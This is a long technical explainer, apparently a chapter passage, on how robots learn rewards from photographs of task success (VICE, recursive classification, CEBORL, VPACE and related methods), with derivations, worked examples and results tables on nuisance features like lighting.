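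Robometer had looked reliable in an earlier test, where it scored a random success higher than a random failure about 85 percent of the time. Most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score correctly. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result using control as inference. After training, each outcome's frequency is proportional to its frequency before training times the exponential of its reward. Suppose training triples the weights of successes and wrong-drawer failures, since both score well, and leaves the other 69 percent of attempts unchanged. The weights become 51, 42 and 69, so successes rise from 17 to 31 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 26 percent. A wrong outcome can therefore become more common even if its reward is no higher than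 that of success, as long as it is higher than that of the attempts it replaces.

### The VICE training loop

VICE adds the agent's own attempts to the classifier's training data as comparison states. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the user's success examples, an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
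3. Train the classifier to distinguish the success examples from these records.
4. Update the policy with the new reward, using the chosen query.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the arm finds a pose that the classifier wrongly accepts. The next batch of records is full of that pose, while the success examples don't contain it. Training therefore lowers the pose's score, and the agent has to find reward elsewhere.

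The classifier in step 3 is called a *discriminator*, and Fu and colleagues give its output a fixed form:

D(*s*, *a*) = p(*s*, *a*) / ( p(*s*, *a*) + π(*a* | *s*) )

Here p is the network's score for success and π is the probability that the current policy takes this action. Since π can be calculated directly from the policy, the network only has to learn p. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. The log p term rewards success, and the −log π term rewards varied actions, as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

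For example, if p is 0.6 and the policy takes the action 20 percent of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. When the policy takes the action 60 percent of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. The discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent's behaviour from the user's examples, but p is still 0.6, so the network retains what it learned about success. An ordinary classifier's output, with no separate π, would have moved towards 0.5 for everything.

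Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes also become negative examples for the discriminator. The discriminator then trains on similar images with opposite labels, so it gives them an intermediate value. This value is still higher than the one it gives failures, which resemble none of the user's examples. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) confirms that the policy's own states are the correct source of negative examples for this method.

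The theory doesn't fully cover the algorithm, because the derivation assumes that the policy visits all states equally often, which no useful policy does. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison states are therefore a biased sample. VICE's reward also measures resemblance to the user's examples rather than success itself. *TAD* (2026), a method for training a student robot policy to behave like a teacher, uses the same log D − log(1 − D) formula and describes the reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success".

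### Three simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three tasks:

- **Maze:** a point has to move through a small maze, using images from above.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot has to crawl to a place three metres away, using its joint angles and coordinates.
- **Pusher:** a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a goal, using images and joint readings.

They compared it with a frozen classifier trained on the success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true binary signal, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

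| Task | Success examples | Query | Frozen classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | 1,000 | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | 500 | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the frozen classifier every time. The difference was small in Maze, given how much the runs varied, but large in Ant. With the frozen classifier, the ant either made hardly any progress or ended up further from the goal than it started. VICE did about as well with ALL as with ANY.

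VICE beat the true signal on Pusher, which is more surprising. The true signal stays at 0 until the cylinder reaches the goal region, so an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from. VICE's estimate can rise as the cylinder gets closer, which guides the agent there. On this task, VICE did about as well as a reward that Fu and colleagues wrote by hand using the positions of the arm, cylinder and goal. VICE also had a better average than the true signal on Ant, but the results varied too much across the five runs to show that it was better.

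In Maze, the true signal did better and gave nearly the same result in every run. The agent probably reaches the goal often enough by wandering around the small maze to learn from a yes-or-no signal. The extra guidance is then less useful, and errors in the learned probabilities can still mislead the agent.

Few users would take 10,000 photographs of a finished task. Singh and colleagues' version of VICE used only 80 per task on the physical robot. The robot draped the cloth in all ten trials and shelved the book in six, but it never got the mug onto the coaster. With a frozen classifier, it failed every trial of every task. Retraining the classifier clearly helped, but 80 photographs still weren't enough for every task.

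None of these experiments tested whether the network ignored nuisance features. Fu and colleagues describe no variation in lighting or background, and Singh's team varied where objects started but reports no tests under a different lamp or on a different table. The results can't show invariance indirectly either, because a network that relied on the tablecloth would still guide the robot well as long as the tablecloth stayed the same. To measure invariance, someone would have to change the lamp without moving the mug and check whether the estimated probability of success stays nearly the same.

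The training loop also doesn't guarantee that the reward will ignore irrelevant features. The discriminator improves by using any difference between the user's examples and the agent's recorded states, so if the user took the photographs in daylight and the robot practises in the evening, brightness alone will separate them. Whether this happens depends on the agent's recorded states as well as the success examples.

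### When the goal is hard to find

VICE's guidance can also fail when the agent has to explore a lot to get near the goal. Li and colleagues use the example of a maze with the agent in one corner and the success examples in the opposite one. A classifier can separate the two perfectly by drawing a sharp boundary anywhere between them. It may then give every state the agent has visited a probability close to 0, so the reward doesn't show the agent which way to go. The usual techniques for smoothing a classifier, such as stopping its training early, can produce a reward that rises as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks. In a maze, this can lead the agent into a dead end next to the goal.

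MURAL builds on VICE but accounts for the classifier's uncertainty. It scores a state by comparing how well the classifier could fit the data if that state were a success with how well it could if the state were a failure. If the classifier treats every state separately, a state that isn't among the success examples scores 1 / (N + 2), where N is the number of times the agent has visited it. An unvisited state scores 0.5 and one with eight visits scores 0.1, which encourages the agent to visit new states. With a neural network, the success examples also affect the scores of similar states, which makes exploration less random. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, MURAL learned more efficiently than VICE and explored much more of the maze.

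### Contrasting successful and failed attempts

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, also train a discriminator on successful and other experience, but they use whole attempts. They label every state and action in a successful attempt as a positive example and every one in a failed attempt as a negative example. The robot can therefore learn that reaching for the mug is worthwhile, even though reaching doesn't complete the task. Tsao and colleagues contrast this with Fu's approach, where the classifier learns only whether a state is itself a success.

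They add the following bonus to an ordinary reward of 1 for completing the task:

λ · log ( *w*⁺(*s*, *a*) / *w*⁻(*s*, *a*) )

Here *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the frequencies of this state and action, at this step, among successful and failed attempts. Suppose the robot is gripping the mug's handle at step 10 in 60 percent of its successful attempts and 10 percent of its failed ones. The ratio is 6 and its logarithm is 1.8, so with λ at 0.05, the value they used in most of their simulated tests, the bonus is 0.09. They limit the size of the logarithm and prove that in a world without randomness the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. In practice the discriminator estimates the ratio, and the logarithm is log D − log(1 − D), as in VICE.

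VICE adds the robot's new successes to the negatives and keeps the user's examples as the only positives, while success visitation matching adds them to the positives and uses only failed attempts as negatives. When Tsao and colleagues mixed successful attempts into the negative set, the robot learned more slowly the more they added.

They tested the full method mainly on robots that already had some training. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, it raised success rates above 80 percent and learned faster than the alternatives. It also passed 80 percent on three tasks with a physical arm. One of the alternatives used a fixed set of early successes as positives and all later attempts as negatives, much as VICE does. But that set came from only 20 initial attempts, and on some tasks the robot began with a success rate of 1 or 2 percent, so the set may have contained no successes. When the robot instead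 started with 200 successful demonstrations, a method with fixed positives did just as well, without any reward for completing the task.

Tsao and colleagues say that their approach significantly outperforms methods like Fu's, but they did not test VICE itself. A comparison with VICE would also be uneven, because success visitation matching needs to know whether each attempt succeeded, which success examples are supposed to make unnecessary. In their experiments, the simulator or a person watching the robot provided this information. A classifier trained on success examples could provide it instead, as in *PAKT*, but any attempt it wrongly labeled a success would join the positives, and the bonus would encourage the robot to repeat it.

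## How does recursive classification learn without a reward function?

VICE learns a reward from the success examples, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which earlier actions lead to it. Recursive classification of examples (RCE), which Eysenbach and colleagues proposed for example-based control, combines both steps in one classifier. Given a state and an action, the classifier estimates how likely the task is to be done later. A gripper closing around the mug's handle should therefore score higher than one moving away, even though the mug isn't on the coaster in either case.

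This classifier would be easy to train if every moment of the robot's experience were labelled with whether success followed, but the robot has only the user's success examples and a long record of its own unlabelled attempts. As Eysenbach explains, the program can fill in the missing labels, because a state is likely to lead to success if the next state is. It labels each step using the classifier's own prediction for the next step, which is why the method is called recursive.

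### The probability of future success

"Later on" needs an exact meaning. Suppose that at every step, starting now, someone stops the clock with probability 1 − γ and checks whether the task is done. The number γ is the *discount factor*. The probability of future success is the chance that the task is done when the clock stops:

p(*e*₊ = 1 | *s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^Δ · P(the task is done Δ steps from now)

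The sum runs over Δ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Eysenbach and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so Δ averages 99 steps.

Recursive classification's objective is like VICE's AT query with a random time step. The agent does best if it succeeds early and stays successful, because if a mug sits on the coaster for one step and then falls off, the randomly chosen step will probably be a different one. The agent also takes risks that a VICE agent would avoid, such as the hard shove that usually breaks the mug, because recursive classification averages probabilities instead of their logarithms.

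### Deriving the loss

The classifier, *C*, has to separate two groups of state-action pairs. The positives are pairs that lead to success under the current policy, and the negatives are all the pairs in the agent's experience, good or bad. If the positives carry a weight equal to the overall probability of success, the best possible classifier satisfies

*C*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − *C*(*s*, *a*)) = p(*e*₊ = 1 | *s*, *a*)

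The ratio on the left lies between 0 and 1, so *C* should never exceed 0.5. A pair that always leads to success has the same total weight among the negatives as among the positives, so the classifier should assign it a probability of 0.5.

Training should raise log *C* on the positives and log(1 − *C*) on the negatives. The program can draw negatives from its records, but it can't draw positives, because nobody has marked which moments led to success. Eysenbach and colleagues solve this in three steps:

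1. **Reweight the experience.** By Bayes' rule, averaging over the positives is the same as averaging over all recorded pairs with each one weighted by its probability of future success.
2. **Split that probability into now and later.** It equals (1 − γ) p(*e* = 1 | *s*) + γ E[p(*e*₊ = 1 | *s*′, *a*′)], where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action.
3. **Replace both parts with available data.** The success examples supply the "now" part, on the assumption that the user came across each state about as often as the agent does. The classifier's own ratio at the next step, *w* = *C*(*s*′, *a*′) / (1 − *C*(*s*′, *a*′)), supplies the "later" part.

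The program then maximises

(1 − γ) E_success[log *C*] + E_experience[γ*w* log *C* + log(1 − *C*)]

Each term pushes the classifier's output in one direction:

- (1 − γ) log *C* pushes it towards 1 on the user's success examples.
- log(1 − *C*) pushes it towards 0 on everything the agent has done.
- γ*w* log *C* pushes it back up on those recorded pairs whose next step looks promising.

For example, if γ and *w* are both 0.9, the upward push on a recorded pair has a weight of 0.81 and the downward push a weight of 1, so the output settles at 0.81 / 1.81, or about 0.45. If *w* is 0, only the downward push remains.

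The program also trains the policy to choose actions with a high *C*. Like Singh's version of VICE, it pairs each success example with an action from the current policy. In the derivation, these actions come from the average of all the policies that collected the data, but using the current policy worked at least as well in tests. The agent can reuse old attempts, and adding RCE to an existing Q-learning program takes only a few lines of code.

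### A chain of three states

Substituting the ratio into the second step gives a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one:

*C*/(1 − *C*) at (*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) p(*e* = 1 | *s*) + γ E[*C*/(1 − *C*) at (*s*′, *a*′)]

Suppose the robot is holding the mug over the table (A), moves it over the coaster (B) and puts it down (G). The robot has only one action in each state, the mug stays on the coaster once it is there, and γ is 0.9. At G, the ratio *x* satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.9*x*, so *x* is 1. At B, *x* is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at A it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

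The program can reach these values by starting with zeros and applying the equation repeatedly.

| State | Ratio after 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 50 | Final ratio | Final classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.805 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.171 | 0.895 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.5 |

Information about success moves back one state per update. To speed this up, Eysenbach and colleagues average the usual label with one based on the prediction ten steps ahead, a technique called *n-step returns*.

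The final outputs are close together even though the task is done only in G, so RCE's classifier is a poor way to check whether a task is finished. The classifier also shouldn't ignore every nuisance feature. The gripper's position doesn't affect whether the mug is on the coaster, but a gripper near the mug can finish sooner, so the probability of future success depends on it. Only features like the lamp, which affect neither success nor the steps needed to reach it, should leave the output unchanged.

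The equation is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, with (1 − γ) p(*e* = 1 | *s*) as the reward. So the mathematics of RCE contains a reward, but nobody has to write it or train a separate network to estimate it.

### What the convergence proof covers

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges in the *tabular* setting, where the program keeps a separate entry for every state and action. In this setting, RCE's average update equals a step of value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly applying a Bellman equation. They also prove that if the classifier is exact, switching to the action with the highest classifier output in each state never makes the policy worse.

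But a table can't learn to ignore anything. If the user took every photograph under a bright lamp and the robot practises under a dim one, the robot's states and the success examples share no entries, and the ratio stays at 0 in every state the robot visits. To recognise success under different lighting, the robot needs a model that treats similar states similarly, such as a neural network, and the proof doesn't cover such models.

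With neural networks, the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, but the policies still worked because a policy needs only the right ranking of actions. Forcing the output to stay below 0.5, as the theory requires, made no noticeable difference. On one task the estimates were too low, and the team got much better results by training two classifiers and using the higher estimate instead of the lower.

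### Seven simulated tasks

In the main experiments, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift it, put a lid on a box and move an object from one bin to another. A simulated hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. The agents received numerical states and 200 success examples per task.

The comparison included SQIL, VICE and three other methods that, like VICE, learn a separate reward model (DAC, ORIL and PURL), some of them also in frozen versions. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the user's examples and 0 to everything else, then runs ordinary Q-learning. RCE scored highest on all seven tasks, and only RCE solved hammering and bin picking. Earlier researchers trained agents to hammer using a reward that combined the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail and whether the nail was in.

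The team had also tried adapting their earlier goal-conditioned method to sets of success examples. It scored about 0.07 on the pushing task, while RCE scored 0.2.

RCE worked about equally well with any γ from 0.95 to 0.998, but worse with 0.9 or 0.999. A γ of 0.9 probably did worse because the arm tasks lasted 151 steps. Success 100 steps away adds only about 0.00003 to the ratio when γ is 0.9, compared with 0.37 when γ is 0.99.

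In all five arm tasks, the gripper was touching or holding the object in every success example, so the examples did not vary everything that was irrelevant. A drawer is open whether or not anything is touching the handle, but the agent could not learn that from these examples. Showing contact in every example probably helped here, since the agent has to touch the object anyway.

The hammering and door scores may also overstate what the agents learned, because an example of a nail in a board doesn't rule out throwing the hammer. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents trained in the same simulations learned high-scoring policies that threw the hammer or hit the door handle without grasping it.

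### Reaching for objects of different sizes

Three further tasks used images, and these bear more directly on what the agent learned to ignore.

| Task | What the success examples show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a puck that starts in a random place | Gripper at the puck | All methods made progress, RCE fastest |
| Reach an object of random size | Gripper at the object | All methods made progress, RCE fastest |
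| Clear an object off the table | No object, gripper in a random place | Only RCE made progress |

In the size task, the simulator drew a new radius between 5 and 10 cm and a new height between 1 and 9 cm for each attempt, so the object could be anything from a flat disc to a squat cylinder.

The encoder, the part of the network that compresses the images, had random, untrained weights in every method, because this worked at least as well as training them and was much faster. The encoder therefore can't have learned to discard the object's size. If the agent learned to ignore size, it did so in the layers that use the encoder's output.

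But the test doesn't show that it ignored size in general. The new sizes came from the same range as those in the examples, and the score measured only how far the gripper moved towards the object. Eysenbach and colleagues don't mention changing the object's position in this task. If the object stayed in one place, an agent could have scored well by always moving to the same spot without using the image. Even in the position task, the puck's starting place varied only within a 4 cm square, so a gripper that always went to the middle of the square would end up within 3 cm of the puck. Neither task changed the lighting or background.

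The clearing task is better evidence that variation helped. Its examples had little in common except the missing object. The gripper's position varied across them by 40 cm in each horizontal direction and 28 cm vertically, so a learner would have found no consistent gripper position to look for.

RCE and all the methods it was compared with failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that image inputs make it hard for a method to learn from its own next-step predictions.

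### Was the new loss responsible?

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it doesn't use a separate success classifier. SQIL doesn't use one either, yet RCE outperformed it in their experiments. But the comparison was uneven, because RCE used n-step returns and SQIL didn't.

Ablett and colleagues repeated the comparison between RCE and SQIL with Eysenbach's code, but gave SQIL the n-step returns that RCE already used. The two methods then performed almost identically. That version of SQIL used a classification loss instead of the original squared error. When Ablett's team ran their own implementation of SQIL with squared error, it outperformed both on average. In their wider tests, SQIL also did better than DAC, which trains a separate classifier. Learning future success directly may therefore be a good idea, but it is doubtful that RCE's particular weights and labels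 give it an advantage.

### Learning from recorded attempts

RCE collects new attempts during training, which is slow and can be dangerous on a physical robot. *Example-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning without Rewards* (Hatch, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to learn from a fixed set of recordings. The main difficulty is that the classifier may give a high score to an action that never appears in the recordings, and the robot can't try the action to check the score. The paper's method, CEBORL, lowers the scores of such actions and raises those of recorded ones.

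*Learning what matters in a task from varied examples of success* tested the method on images of a table with a dial, a door, a drawer, a lever and a sliding plate. The recordings contained 7,500 attempts, of which only 5 to 7 percent completed any given task. They didn't indicate which object the robot was meant to use, so the agent had to infer from the success examples which of the five tasks to learn.

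| Method | Dial | Door | Drawer | Lever | Plate | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBORL | 75% | 93% | 0% | 56% | 93% | 63% |
| RCE | 28% | 37% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Pixel distance to success images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 99% | 35% |

The last method crudely rewards pixel-by-pixel similarity to the success images, with the same kind of caution about unrecorded actions. It beat CEBORL on the lever and plate tasks but failed completely on the others. CEBORL also needs a reasonable number of failures in the recordings, since otherwise the classifier has too little to contrast with success.

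*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates learning how the world behaves from specifying what the user wants. Its method learns a model of which states tend to follow a given state and action, many steps ahead, and the paper shows that such a model can represent the Q-values of example-based control. In the chain above, an agent that starts in A has probability 0.1 of being in A when the clock stops, 0.09 of being in B and 0.81 of being in G. If success means G, the value of A is 0.81. If the user later supplies examples of B instead, the value becomes 0.09, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

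Hatch and colleagues demonstrated this with a model trained only on recordings of a robot closing a drawer. They then used the model to open the drawer, leave it half closed and reach for points at different distances. The method also outperformed methods that learn a reward first across a range of tasks with numerical states and images.

### Adding simpler tasks

An agent that has only pictures of the finished task may take a very long time to complete it for the first time. Ablett and colleagues therefore also gave the agent success examples of simpler tasks, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Their method, VPACE, trains a policy for each task, including the main one, and switches between them during an attempt. All the policies learn from the shared experience, but only the main task's policy is used after training.

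With this wider range of behaviour, VPACE, which builds on SQIL with squared error, gave some unfamiliar states a higher estimated value than success itself. Agents therefore sought out those states, for example by grasping two blocks at once. Ablett and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever the value of an ordinary state exceeds the average value of the success examples. RCE doesn't need this penalty, because its training label for an ordinary state, γ*w* / (1 + γ*w*), is always below the label of 1 for a success example.

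On average across 19 simulated tasks, VPACE learned faster than the earlier example-based methods. On a physical arm, it learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. The team collected all the examples for these tasks, 50 for each main or simpler task, in under a minute.

On two difficult block tasks, adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance. Ablett and colleagues think the agent was rewarded as much for the intermediate states in the demonstrations as for the final ones. An agent with the true success signal but no examples never completed either task.

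These results provide little evidence about nuisance features in images, because the agents received numbers rather than images. On the physical arm, a printed marker gave the position of the drawer or door. The success examples for each task also formed roughly one cluster, so the tests don't show whether VPACE can handle a goal with several separate solutions.

### Success probabilities from labelled attempts

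Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, also train a model on its own later predictions, but their data are robot attempts that each end with a label of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The model learns to predict that label at the last step, and at every earlier step it learns to match its prediction one step later. They prove that, in the ideal case, the model's prediction at every step equals the probability of eventual success.

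If half of the attempts that reach a certain point succeed, the estimate there should be 0.5. A step later, it may be 0.9 in attempts where the grip is firm and 0.1 where the mug is slipping, but the average must still be 0.5. There is no discounting, so all three states in the chain above, where success is certain, would score 1.

The model, eVTA₀, starts from a pretrained image and text model and takes recent camera images and a task description as input. In one failed attempt, its estimate rose as the robot lifted a bowl, fell when the bowl became unstable, and stayed low after the bowl tipped over. The score from Robometer, the general reward model that trained robots to open the wrong drawer, stayed high.

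Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the estimate to get the reward, because with a positive reward at every step, the robot could get more reward by taking longer. With this reward, a robot policy improved by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four groups of simulated tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, it gained 10.8 points, while training on the success labels alone lowered performance by 1.4 points and training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8. On physical robots, they also kept retraining eVTA₀ on new attempts, and success rates rose by 20 to 26 percent. This was 8 to 12 percent better than with a fixed eVTA₀ trained on the same attempts.

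So a model can learn from its own next-step predictions on images, which RCE failed to do on harder tasks. Pretraining may be the reason, but Wu's robots also started with policies that could already do part of the task, and the simulated robot had learned from 40 demonstrations. The method also brings back the separate reward model that RCE removed, and it needs a success or failure label for every attempt, which a user with only photographs of finished tasks can't provide.

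## What are the examples compared with, and why does it matter?

VICE and RCE both train a classifier to tell the user's success examples from comparison states, and the classifier can use any difference between the two groups, including the lighting. It will therefore learn to ignore the lamp only if the lamp varies in the photographs and is on about as often during the robot's attempts as in the photographs.

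### The density ratio

Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and comparison states, and a particular view makes up 6 percent of the examples and 2 percent of the comparison states. Three out of four times that this view comes up in training, its label is "success", so the classifier's best estimate for it is 0.75. If P(*x*) is the frequency of state *x* among the examples and Q(*x*) its frequency among the comparison states, the best estimate is

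D(*x*) = P(*x*) / (P(*x*) + Q(*x*)), so that D(*x*) / (1 − D(*x*)) = P(*x*) / Q(*x*)

P/Q is called the *density ratio*, and here it is 3. As Tsao and colleagues point out, a program can estimate this ratio by training a classifier, without working out how common each state is in either set. VICE's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the logarithm of this ratio.

The formula describes an ideal classifier, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them. Real networks also prefer some features to others, but even an ideal classifier can reward the robot for an irrelevant lamp. To see why, split the ratio into one factor for the mug's position *m* and one for the lamp *l*:

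P(*m*, *l*) / Q(*m*, *l*) = [P(*m*) / Q(*m*)] × [P(*l* | *m*) / Q(*l* | *m*)]

The second factor compares how often the lamp is on, or off, in the two sets when the mug is in the same place. The lamp affects the reward unless this factor is always 1.

Suppose the lamp is on in half the photographs but in only 10 percent of the robot's experience, regardless of where the mug is. The lamp's factor is 0.5/0.1 = 5 when it is on and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 when it is off. The first factor is nine times the second, so the robot gets ln 9, or about 2.2, more reward with the lamp on. The table shows how this affects the whole reward. Its frequencies are invented and assume that the gripper sometimes blocks the camera's view of the coaster.

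| View | Lamp | Share of photographs | Share of experience | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug visible on coaster | on | 40% | 2% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Mug visible on coaster | off | 40% | 18% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Gripper hides coaster | on | 10% | 2% | 5 | 1.6 |
| Gripper hides coaster | off | 10% | 18% | 0.56 | −0.6 |
| Mug visible off coaster | on or off | 0% | 60% | 0 | −∞ |

The robot gets a higher reward for hiding the coaster while the lamp is on than for putting the mug visibly in place while the lamp is off. As with the Gaussian, this changes the best policy only if the robot can affect the light, for example by reaching the switch or pushing the mug into a brighter part of the table.

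A Gaussian fitted to the same photographs would give the lamp little weight, because the lamp varies widely among them. The classifier handles the blue tablecloth better than the Gaussian does. If the cloth is blue in every photograph and every attempt, its factor is 1/1, so it doesn't affect the classifier's reward even though it never varied. But neither set includes a white cloth, so the data don't determine how the classifier will score one.

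The user can fix the problem with the lamp by turning it on for half of the robot's practice, but this only works for features the user thinks of. Success visitation matching, the method from Tsao's team, avoids much of the problem because both sets it compares come from the robot's own attempts. Unless the light affects the robot's chances of success, the lamp should be on about equally often in successful and failed attempts.

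### How often the user sees each state

The comparison states also affect how the robot ranks different ways of succeeding. Eysenbach and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule:

p(*e* = 1 | *s*) = p_U(*s* | *e* = 1) · p_U(*e* = 1) / p_U(*s*)

The left side is the probability that state *s* counts as success. On the right, p_U(*s* | *e* = 1) is how often *s* appears among the user's successes, p_U(*e* = 1) is the user's overall success rate, and p_U(*s*) is how often the user is in state *s*, successfully or not. The photographs provide only p_U(*s* | *e* = 1). If most of them show the same solution, that solution may be the most reliable, or the user may have tried it most often.

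A method that learns from success examples must therefore assume something about p_U(*s*). RCE assumes that the user visits each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data. Eysenbach's team says that earlier methods, including VICE, make the same assumption without stating it. In their example, the assumption fails when a person tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level but the robot mostly deals with shelves near the ground. The robot would rate the high shelf as more satisfactory, though that shelf may be much harder for it to reach.

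They also compare the rewards that the three methods imply. Leaving out constants, these are:

- **DisCo RL:** e^r(*s*) = p(*e* = 1 | *s*) · p_U(*s*), which favours states that the user visits often.
- **VICE:** e^r(*s*) = p(*e* = 1 | *s*) · p_U(*s*) / q(*s*), where q(*s*) is the frequency of *s* among the comparison states. This favours states that the user visits more often than the robot does.
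- **RCE:** r(*s*) = p(*e* = 1 | *s*), provided that p_U(*s*) equals q(*s*). If it doesn't, RCE's reward includes the same factor p_U(*s*) / q(*s*) as VICE's.

Suppose 80 percent of the user's photographs show the high shelf and 20 percent show the low one, only because the user uses the high shelf four times as often. In the robot's experience, 1 percent of states have the object on the high shelf and 4 percent have it on the low one. The table shows how strongly each comparison favours the first option over the second, for the shelves and for the lamp. The DisCo RL entries are based on the assumption that the goal distribution matches the photographs exactly.

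| Options | DisCo RL (no comparison) | VICE and RCE (robot's experience) | Ideal (all the user's states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low shelf | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Lamp on or off | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Ideally, the examples would be compared with everything the user sees, including failures, because the user's habits and lighting would then cancel out. A user could approximate this by also photographing the mug in wrong places during the same session. But known failures don't always help. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE states from the start of each attempt as extra failures, the results stayed about the same for hammering and got worse for opening a door.

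They report that RCE often works even when its assumption is false. This is plausible because a clearly failed state never appears among the examples, so an ideal classifier gives it a ratio of 0 whatever the user's habits are. The wrong comparison set mainly changes which successes the robot prefers, or how it scores views that don't clearly show whether the task is done.

### Planning for the worst case

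Instead of assuming a particular p_U(*s*), the agent can look for a policy that does as well as possible under the least favourable one. Eysenbach and colleagues call this *robust example-based control*. It works like a game in which an opponent sees the agent's policy and then chooses p_U to make the estimated success as low as possible:

max over π, min over p_U, of Σ p^π(*s*) · p_U(*s* | *e* = 1) / p_U(*s*)

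Here p^π(*s*) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy π spends in state *s*. The opponent lowers a success state's value by supposing that the user visited it very often, but the frequencies must add up to 1, so it can't do this for every state. Its best choice is to make p_U(*s*) proportional to the square root of p^π(*s*) · p_U(*s* | *e* = 1). The agent's score is then

( Σ √( p^π(*s*) · p_U(*s* | *e* = 1) ) )²

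The sum in the brackets measures the overlap between the states that the agent visits and the success examples. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no states in common. It also equals 1 − H²/2, where H² is the *squared Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

H² = Σ ( √p^π(*s*) − √p_U(*s* | *e* = 1) )²

The robust agent therefore tries to visit the success states in the same proportions as the examples. If half the photographs show the low shelf and half show the other shelf, a robot that always uses the low shelf scores 0.5 and one that divides its time equally scores 1. The second robot would still have some success if all the photographs of one shelf turned out to be mislabelled.

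The lamp still matters in the robust version. If the robot can control the lamp, it scores highest by keeping it on half the time, as in the photographs, because it has to match the examples in every feature.

Ordinary RCE can behave similarly if the robot keeps collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a flat map with two groups of success states, one closer to the agent than the other. With a fixed, evenly spread set of comparison states, the agent went straight to the closer group. When it regularly added new attempts to the set, it visited both groups. Each visit to the closer group made those states more common in the comparison set, which lowered their ratio and made the other group more attractive.

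They prove that the robust solution is a *fixed point* of this repeated procedure, meaning that an agent that reaches it has no reason to change. They describe this result as "quite weak". The result requires a policy that visits states exactly as often as they appear among the examples, so the agent would have to spend every step in a success state, including the steps before it has picked up the mug. The proof also doesn't show that the agent will ever reach the fixed point. If it does, the ratio is the same for every state it visits, so every policy looks equally good and the reward gives the agent no reason to stay there.

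### When the robot starts to succeed

As the robot improves, its own successes enter the comparison set, and the mug's position becomes less useful for telling the photographs from the robot's states, but the lamp stays as useful as before. The table shows how accurately a classifier could separate equal numbers of photographs and robot states using only one of these features, assuming the lamp is on in half the photographs and 10 percent of the robot's states.

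| Robot states with mug on coaster | Accuracy using the mug | Accuracy using the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 55% | 70% |

An ideal classifier would use both features and still give clear failures the lowest score. But a real network that has learned to recognise the mug can gain more accuracy by using the lamp, and its reward then becomes less and less informative about the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy can then settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

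Żołna, Reed and colleagues showed this happening with simulated robot arms in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). They studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which has a training loop like VICE's but uses images from complete demonstrations instead of success examples.

In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, and a person steered it through 100 demonstrations. GAIL could learn to lift the block from these, but it failed when the team added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks were at the start of each demonstration, so it could identify a demonstration from those positions, regardless of whether the arm had lifted anything.

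To confirm this, Żołna and colleagues started the robot's training attempts with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations. The positions then no longer distinguished the demonstrations from the attempts, and the robot learned much better. The positions varied in both versions of the experiment, but they varied in the same way across demonstrations and attempts only in the second.

### Unlearning the difference

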